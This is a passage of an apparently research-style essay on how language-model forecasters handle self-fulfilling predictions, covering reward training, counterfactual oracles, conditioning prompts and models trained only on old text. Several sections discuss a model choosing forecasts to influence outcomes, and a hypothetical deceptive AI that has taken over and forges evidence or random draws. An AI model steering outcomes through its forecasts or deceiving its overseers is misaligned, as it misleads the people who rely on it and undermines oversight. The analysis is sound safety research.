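| 1 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The answer with the highest prior probability remains the most likely until β falls below 0.21, when the highest-scoring answer overtakes it. This threshold depends on the prior. If the original model had given "90%" a probability of only 1%, β would have to fall below about 0.04 before "90%" became the most likely answer.

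This calculation includes only two possible reports. A real model could also write "98%", which has an expected score of −0.25 although it is not a fixed point. If the original model gave "98%" a probability of 1% and "90%" a probability of 30%, "98%" would become more likely than "90%" once β fell below about 0.02. A strong enough reward therefore makes the model favor an exaggerated forecast over the self-consistent ones.

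The penalty also preserves the prior only if it measures distance from the original model. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a forecaster with the standard GRPO algorithm and reset the reference distribution to the current model at the start of each round. With these resets, the penalty slows the change but doesn't limit how far it goes. If every round reached its optimum, each would multiply the odds of "90%" by exp(0.175/β), so even with β = 1, "90%" would lead after five rounds.

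Developers can also limit the change by stopping training early. Hubinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which training with an explicit KL penalty achieved no more true reward than early stopping at the same distance from the original model. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that the exact form of the limit matters little, although Korbak's result strictly applies only to the explicit penalty.

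### What the reward measures

The scores in the table assume that investors read the forecast and react before anyone grades it. Most rewards don't work this way.

To train a model on human approval, developers have people compare pairs of answers and train a second model to predict which answer people prefer. The second model's output is the reward. In the crash example, this reward can outweigh the prior if it favours "90%" by more than 0.85β, perhaps because the raters like bold answers. But the raters judge the forecast before its outcome is known, so their preference would be the same if no investor ever saw the forecast. Approval can therefore change which fixed point the model reports without rewarding the model for making a forecast come true.

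Developers can also reward accuracy on questions that are already resolved. They ask about an event that happened after the model's training text ends, then compare the forecast with the recorded outcome. The forecast can't affect this outcome, so the model does best by reporting honestly. The reward can still override the prior. It can favour 0.41, a forecast that would be wrong if published, as can retraining on the outcomes of a 70/30 mix of forecasts.

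A reward for accuracy creates an incentive to choose among fixed points only when the published forecast can affect the outcome it is scored on. In that case, if 20% and 90% are both fixed points, a forecast of 90% gets a higher reward because of how publishing it affects the outcome.

### Forecasters trained on past questions

Most recent projects that train language models to forecast use resolved questions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that waiting for events to resolve is too slow for training. They used other language models to turn news articles into about 52,000 questions with known answers. Turtel and colleagues used 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and later added 100,000 generated ones. The company Mantic trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions, according to Thinking Machines'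 *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*.

All three projects base their reward at least partly on the *Brier score*. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. On new questions, the best system from Turtel and colleagues scored 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the model they started from and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices. The score of Mantic's model rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight, which put it level with the best general-purpose models.

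*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trained a model on resolved Polymarket events, but this model searched for its own evidence and forecast each event on several dates before it happened. One of the paper's proofs assumes that, for a given question and set of evidence, the model's reports are independent of the outcome. This assumption is reasonable for past events but would fail for a forecast that moved the market.

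Training on past questions can still push forecasts towards certainty, for a reason unrelated to influence. GRPO compares several answers to the same question, and its standard version divides each answer's advantage over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ye and colleagues show that this division shifts the training target from the true probability q of an outcome to a value proportional to q/σ, where σ is the spread of the model's rewards when that outcome occurs.

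When a yes-or-no event is scored with a Brier reward and the model's forecasts cluster closely around p, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards trains the model toward the true odds multiplied by p/(1 − p). If the true probability is 0.7 and the model already forecasts 0.7, the target becomes 0.84, and as the forecasts move toward the target, it rises further. Turtel and colleagues saw this effect with standard GRPO, where 39% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability range, compared with 8% after they removed the division. Extreme forecasts from a trained model are therefore poor evidence that it prefers predictable outcomes.

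The choice of scoring rule also affects the trained forecaster, even among proper rules, which all make honest reporting the best strategy in theory. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five proper rules on resolved news questions, keeping the model, data and amount of training the same. Training with the Brier score gave the best Brier score, and training with the log score gave the best log score and the best calibration on the paper's main measure.

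### Rewards from events that are still open

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward closer to one that a forecast could influence. Each evening, the system prompts a model for forecasts about 500 events that should resolve the next day. About 24 hours later, it looks up the outcomes, computes Brier rewards and updates the model. Three small open models generally improved over eight days of this training.

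The outcomes were undecided when the models answered, but the system stored the forecasts for later scoring and did not need to publish them. Many of the questions were about things no forecast could change, such as the highest temperature in Dallas on a given day. The same procedure would reward influence if farmers read the models' forecasts of hog prices before deciding when to sell.

Even then, GRPO might not favour the best-scoring fixed point. Han and colleagues sample four forecasts for each question and score them all against the same outcome. Suppose that, in the crash example, a program publishes one of the four forecasts at random. Whether it publishes "90%" or "20%", the answers in the group that match the published forecast beat the others by an average of 0.49 in Brier score.

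Neither forecast gains from causing a more certain outcome, because every answer in the group is scored on the same outcome, which the published answer influenced. Training instead favors the forecast that the program publishes more often. With a 70/30 prior, that is "20%", so the average update reinforces the prior by making "20%" even more likely. To reward "90%" for its effect on certainty, developers would have to publish each forecast to a separate market and score it on that market's outcome. "90%" would then have an advantage of 0.07.

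### A conditioned predictor or an agent

Hubinger and colleagues consider two descriptions of a model after reinforcement learning. It may still be a predictor, but one that behaves as if conditioned on something that earns a high reward, such as "the following text is helpful". Or it may have become an agent that directly pursues the reward or some other goal. They call the first description the *RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis* and consider it plausible but uncertain.

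Post-training could produce an agent in two ways. A model that predicts helpful agents must already represent how they plan, and training could keep this planning ability while discarding the rest of the prediction, which the reward no longer requires. Training could also favor an agent because a simple goal and the ability to work out what earns a reward may together take less of the network to encode than a complicated condition for the model to predict under. A KL penalty and mixing pretraining text into the later training should both help preserve the model's general predictive ability.

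Korbak's formula is evidence for the conditioning hypothesis, but it describes only the probabilities of outputs. A predictor and an agent could both produce π\* on the training prompts and behave differently elsewhere. For example, a model trained on past market questions may have learned to write what a careful economist would write, or to pursue accuracy by any available means. A reward from resolved questions provides no incentive to influence the market, but like the pretraining loss, it can't distinguish between these two possibilities, so it doesn't rule out a goal that would lead a model to influence the market.

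Hubinger and colleagues note another way that trained models depart from the formula. Under the formula, equally rewarded answers should keep their original ratio, but models often settle on one way of earning a high reward and rarely use others that are just as good, which is called *mode collapse*. If this happened with "20%" and "90%", a 70/30 preference could become a near-certain choice even though both answers earned the same reward.

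### Sharpened behaviour or new behaviour

The conditioning view is easier to defend if reinforcement learning only reweights what a base model already does. Much of the evidence comes from mathematics. According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that a base model given hundreds of attempts per problem solved more problems than the model trained from it. The base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model could.

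*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model, always taking the most probable token, answered correctly only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts. Karan and Du showed that sharpening a base model's distribution without any training can nearly match reinforcement learning. The result closest to literal conditioning is Wang and colleagues' finding, reported in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), that a short opening cue, such as "Alright" for Qwen3, gave a base model much of the gain from training.

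Other researchers argue that training creates abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that models improve at simple steps and can then combine them into solutions that the base model did not produce. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.3. It completes the solution about six times in a million. If training raises that probability to 0.9, the model completes the solution about 35% of the time.

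*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. The paper interprets them as new behaviour, but a feature that is inactive on one set of problems could still exist in the base model and respond to other text. In the study of the 29 problems, a further 2,000 training steps in a separate run raised accuracy from 0.300 to 0.408, which the paper considers a modest improvement in reasoning itself.

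These results conflict less than they seem to. A solution that the base model produces once in a thousand attempts would be missing from 64 attempts 94% of the time, so it would look new after training even if training had only made it more common. The ten-step example is also a new ability in practice, although every step was already in the base model's distribution. Short training on problems that the base model sometimes solves seems mostly to reweight its existing solutions, while longer training can produce behaviour that a user would almost never have seen from the base model.

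None of this shows whether a model chooses forecasts for their effects, because a model could become an agent by reusing abilities it already had, or learn new mathematics and remain a predictor. Researchers could test for this by comparing a model's private and public forecasts, as in the test for base models, before and after training on resolved questions. If training moved the public forecasts further towards 0.98 while the evidence about the market stayed the same, it would have taught the model to choose forecasts for their effects, even though the reward never measured those effects.

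## Conditioning and training so that predictions do not refer to themselves

A forecaster has to choose between 0.2 and 0.9 only because investors read the forecast and react to it. If nobody read it, the market would crash with some fixed probability, and that probability would be the only accurate answer. Several proposals would therefore have a model predict a world in which its answer has no influence. But the model also assigns probabilities to the ways such a world could come about, and these can distort the prediction.

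### Hiding the answer at random

An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which developers train only on a few randomly chosen answers. They hide each of these answers until the outcome is known, then score it and update the oracle. People read and use the other answers, which the developers never score.

Let h be the chance that the draw hides the answer, and q₀ the probability of a crash if nobody sees a forecast. Under the log score, the expected score for a report p is

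h · [q₀ ln p + (1 − q₀) ln(1 − p)]

The expected score does not depend on the response function f, so the best report is q₀. Suppose q₀ is 0.3 in the crash example. When the answer stays hidden, a report of 0.3 scores −0.61 on average, while the two stable fixed points, 0.2 and 0.9, score −0.64 and −1.64. This training therefore penalises both fixed points, whereas pretraining on old text does not.

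The answer is usually wrong once people read it. A published forecast of 0.3 leads to a crash probability of 0.25. In the Covid example, the oracle would predict many cases with certainty, and the government would then prevent them. The prediction is still a useful warning if the government understands that it describes what happens when nobody acts on it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* suggests then asking the predictor what would happen if people took a particular action.

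Rubi and Johannes note that this training is slow and expensive. If the draw hides 1% of answers, the developers need a million questions to get 10,000 training examples. People are also likely to ask an important question more than once in different words, so the public may see a hidden answer through another version of the question. Suppose they ask the crash question in two ways, the oracle gives the same answer to both, and separate draws hide each answer with a 5% chance. When one answer is hidden, the public has still seen the other 95% of the time. Repeated training on the resulting outcomes can settle at either 0.21 or 0.84, depending on the oracle's first forecast, so the prior again determines which. If the public saw the other answer only 90% of the time, training could no longer settle at the higher forecast and would settle at about 0.22.

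In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues still listed the best way to train a counterfactual oracle as an open problem. Han and colleagues' FutureWorld system has since trained language models in a partly similar way, by storing their forecasts until the events resolve. But it does not randomly hide answers that people would otherwise have acted on, so it doesn't test whether a model can learn to disregard its readers.

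### Asking about a world in which nobody reads the forecast

Developers could instead describe the condition in a prompt, which requires no new training. The prompt might say that a famous forecasting system published its annual prediction and everyone ignored it. Hubinger and colleagues object that people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may infer a strange explanation. They worry most that it will infer that a deceptive AI has already taken over. The model would then predict a world under that AI's control, and might even write what such an AI would write.

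We can use Bayes' rule to work out when this becomes a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model assigns a prior probability of one in 10,000 to a takeover, and that an AI that had taken over would certainly make the world match the prompt. Suppose also that the market crashes 30% of the time in an ordinary world without a forecast, and 90% of the time after a takeover.

| Chance that people ignore the forecast in an ordinary world | Probability of a takeover, given the prompt | Predicted probability of a crash |
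|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.35 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 0.85 |

The takeover becomes the more likely explanation once the condition is less probable than the takeover was to begin with. Adding detail to the prompt doesn't help if the AI could fake that detail too.

For current base models, fiction seems a more likely source of distortion. In Greek myth, Cassandra's prophecies are always true and nobody believes them. If most ignored forecasts in the training text come from stories like this, a prompt about an ignored forecast makes the model more likely to predict disaster. It should help to give an ordinary reason why nobody reads the forecast, such as a contest in which entries stay sealed until the end of the year, because this doesn't suggest a takeover or a tragedy. Such a setup is harder to arrange for a system so useful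 that everybody would want to read its forecasts.

Hubinger and colleagues prefer a prompt in which people have committed in advance to let a random number decide whether they read the answer, and the draw has come out against reading it. An AI cannot influence a truly random number, so this result should be equally likely with or without a takeover, and the odds of a takeover should stay at one in 10,000. However, the prompt can only contain a report of the draw, which an AI could forge. If an AI that had taken over would always forge it, a result with a one-in-a-thousand chance would again raise the probability of a takeover to 9%. A coin toss can at most double the odds, so it is much safer to leave half the answers unread than to leave very few unread.

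Another difficulty is that people inside the predicted world would also notice an improbable draw. Hubinger and colleagues worry that these people might conclude they are in a simulation and change their behaviour.

### Other predictors with readers

Hiding one forecast is not enough if people read another that is just as influential. If two companies each have a counterfactual oracle, as in the example of OpenAI and DeepMind from Rubi and Johannes, their forecasts p₁ and p₂ in the crash market must satisfy

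p₁ = f(p₂) and p₂ = f(p₁)

Because f always increases, the two forecasts must be equal, so the only solutions are the original fixed points. If both companies used a single draw that hid both answers together, each oracle's only best report would again be 0.3. Every company whose forecasts move the market would have to cooperate for this to work.

Removing the oracle from the predicted world leads to a similar problem. Rubi and Johannes point out that people who want an answer but have no oracle would have a reason to build one. The model would then predict the new oracle's answer, and that oracle would predict a world without itself. The proposal therefore has to exclude all oracles, but it is hard to say what counts as one. Trading programs already act on their own predictions, and people can start an asset bubble without any machine.

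Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the model probably has to predict a world with no powerful AI. They suggest conditioning on events such as a disaster that destroys computer chip factories, a long loss of interest in AI research, or a nuclear war that some researchers survive. None of these conditions can reduce the probability of a powerful AI below the model's estimate that one already exists and is faking the evidence.

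These conditions also change the answer. A forecast for a market that has just lost its chip factories would be of little use to investors in a market that still has them. Rubi and Johannes think such a world could still produce useful research on AI safety, but not advice on policies for delaying advanced AI. They also don't know how to train a model to make these predictions, because no real question is ever resolved in a world where oracles are impossible.

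Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, although it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and accepted the same one dated 2100. They took this as weak evidence that the model treated text about the future as fiction. If so, a prompt set in 2030 could produce a story even when the user asks for a forecast. The tests were informal, and the model is now very old.

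### Predicting the past

A forecast of something that has already happened cannot affect it. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways to use this. Developers can train a model on text up to a certain date and ask only about the period between that date and the present. Or they can train it on all available text and ask about an altered past, for example one in which a nuclear war began in 2020. The training text shows that no such war took place, so the model may treat the prompt as fiction or as evidence of manipulation.

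A model that knows it exists has a further piece of information about the period after its training text ends. Suppose that its text stops in 2020 and that it has to predict whether the market crashed in 2021. Before considering its own existence, it puts the probability at 0.3. It also believes that developers would have had the money to build it in 60% of histories without a crash, but in only 20% of histories with one. By Bayes' rule, its forecast falls to

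0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.125

This inference is sound for the real 2021, because the developers did build the model. It causes problems when they ask about a different history. If a prompt describes a past without AI, the model might still steer the story towards its own creation, because it treats its existence as fixed, and it might even place that creation too early. The story would then contain a predictor with readers, which the date limit was meant to prevent. Hubinger and colleagues think this may be tolerable if the resulting prophecies are self-fulfilling only in the imagined world, but not if they would also be self-fulfilling in the real one.

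### Models trained only on old text

Developers have built many models of the first kind, mainly to study history or test forecasts without hindsight. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists several others. They include TiMaGPT, a series of twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a similar model for classical Chinese.

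One of the largest is talkie, with 13 billion parameters. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report training it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise for TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913, while a modern model's surprise stayed comparatively flat. Both results suggest that the cutoffs work, though modern wording in the descriptions can also raise surprise.

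The cutoffs are not perfect. The 13-billion-parameter talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. According to Levine and colleagues, later facts can get into the training data through misdated documents or introductions and footnotes that editors added to old books. Luo and colleagues mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that sometimes outputs "Digitized by Google".

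That phrase matters more for self-reference than a stray fact about Germany, because a capable model could infer from it that somebody scanned the books long after 1875. Today's models seem unable to make much use of such clues. In Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, Duvenaud explains that talkie is "basically" unaware of its date limit and, as far as the researchers can tell, can't work it out by introspection. So the worry that a model will steer history towards its own creation probably doesn't apply to talkie yet. However, Hubinger and colleagues also require the model to know that it is not living in the past, because otherwise it might believe its forecasts could still influence events. A model with enough knowledge to meet this requirement may also be able to infer its own existence.

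Prompting a modern model is not a good substitute for using a date-limited one. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave a modern model examples of period prose, and its output still did not match the period's style. Fine-tuning produced text that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. They tentatively conclude that reliable simulation of the past may require pretraining on old text. They tested style, but a model that can't write in the style of 1913 when asked is unlikely to reason as if it knew of nothing later.

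Further training can also reintroduce influence from the present. Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade talkie's replies and to hold practice conversations with it, and they accept that this shaped its behaviour. Luo and colleagues limited replies to the vocabulary of old documents plus a short list of function words, but Claude wrote the instructions for their first 1,000 examples. A forecaster could avoid this influence by using either base model directly.

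Training on old text also produces a weaker model. Talkie performs worse on standard tests than a modern model of the same design trained with the same computing power, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 only halves the gap. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

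The more basic limitation is that talkie's forecasts can still affect future events, such as next year's market. Nothing talkie writes can change whether the market crashed in 1931, but if it forecasts a crash for next year and investors read the forecast, 0.2 and 0.9 are again both self-consistent predictions. Which one talkie gives would then depend on what people wrote before 1931. Futurism reports that one user got talkie to predict that the sun would have stopped shining by 1999, so the old texts contain extreme predictions too.

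### Removing text that AI systems wrote

Developers could filter AI-written text out of the training data and keep recent human writing. Hubinger and colleagues hope a model trained this way would learn never to predict an AI system's output, even though it knows such systems exist. They doubt this would work reliably. If even a little AI-written text gets through, the rule "never predict an AI" no longer fits the training data. Nobody knows how to control whether a model learns that rule. A hostile AI could also persuade people to write what it wants.

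Talkie's developers only had to recognise text from after 1930, and their classifier still missed some. Filtering out AI-written text is harder, because AI-written and human-written documents may have the same date and subject and nearly the same style. Tice and colleagues filtered out discussion of AI, whoever wrote it, so their results don't show whether removing AI-written text would work.

Even a filter that removed every AI forecast from the training data would leave the effects of those forecasts in place. For example, it would remove a forecast of a 90% chance of a crash but keep journalists' reports of the crash that the forecast helped to cause.

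### Putting models in order

Treutlein has suggested dividing models into ordered groups. Developers would train the first group only on human text. They could train each later group on the outputs of earlier groups, but never on those of its own group or a later one. If a model simulates the models that wrote its training text, and those simulate the models that wrote theirs, the chain ends with human writers.

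This also addresses the problem of copies coordinating on a convenient answer. A model in the first group has no earlier copies, so its answer is not evidence about who wrote its training text. The second group learns from text already fixed by the first group, and so on for later groups. Each group's training text therefore has only one possible distribution, even if all the models are very similar.

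But even with this order, that distribution still depends on the first prior, and therefore on the human text. Suppose each later group learns from the outcomes the previous one caused. If the first group has the usual 70/30 preference for "20%", later groups approach 0.2, as in the earlier retraining example. If the human forecasters had instead favoured "90%" 65% of the time, the second group would publish 0.655 and later groups would approach 0.9.

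The order also applies only to the training text. When a model from the third group forecasts next year's market, its readers react to the third group's forecasts, so the model still has to assume something about its own output.

Guo and colleagues used a similar order in their self-training experiment, but they studied grammar, not forecasts. Models with yearly cutoffs, such as ChronoGPT, also form a rough order, because the training data for a version with a 2015 cutoff can't include anything a 2020 model wrote. To apply the scheme strictly to recent web pages, developers would need to know which model wrote each page, and most pages don't include that information.

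### Replacing the predictor with a simpler one

Rubi and Johannes also suggest replacing the predictor in the imagined world with a simpler one that gives fixed probabilities. People in that world then have less reason to build another oracle, and the world stays close to the real one. If the replacement always publishes r, the model predicts f(r), which is a single number. The prediction then depends on an assumption that people have written down, rather than on an unspecified prior over the model's own outputs.

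The answer still depends heavily on r. In the crash example, it can range from 0.1, if the replacement always publishes 0, to 0.95, if it always publishes 1. Operators who wanted a self-consistent answer could set r to 0.2 or 0.9 and get the same figure back, but they would have chosen the fixed point themselves. Other people could at least see and criticise that choice. Rubi and Johannes warn that the method becomes risky if the model has any control over how the replacement works.

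Readers might also react differently to the replacement. The function f describes how investors respond to a forecaster they trust. If the investors in the imagined world know that the machine prints "90%" every year, few will sell, and the probability of a crash should stay close to the 0.3 it would have without a forecast. To get f(0.9) instead, the prompt has to make the investors trust an unreliable machine. The model then has to explain why they do, and that explanation again comes from the prior. Rubi and Johannes present the idea without an experiment. A first test could give a base model the same market evidence and vary only the machine's figure and reputation. If the model's forecast followed the figure when investors trusted the machine and stayed near 0.3 when they didn't, the method would be working as intended.
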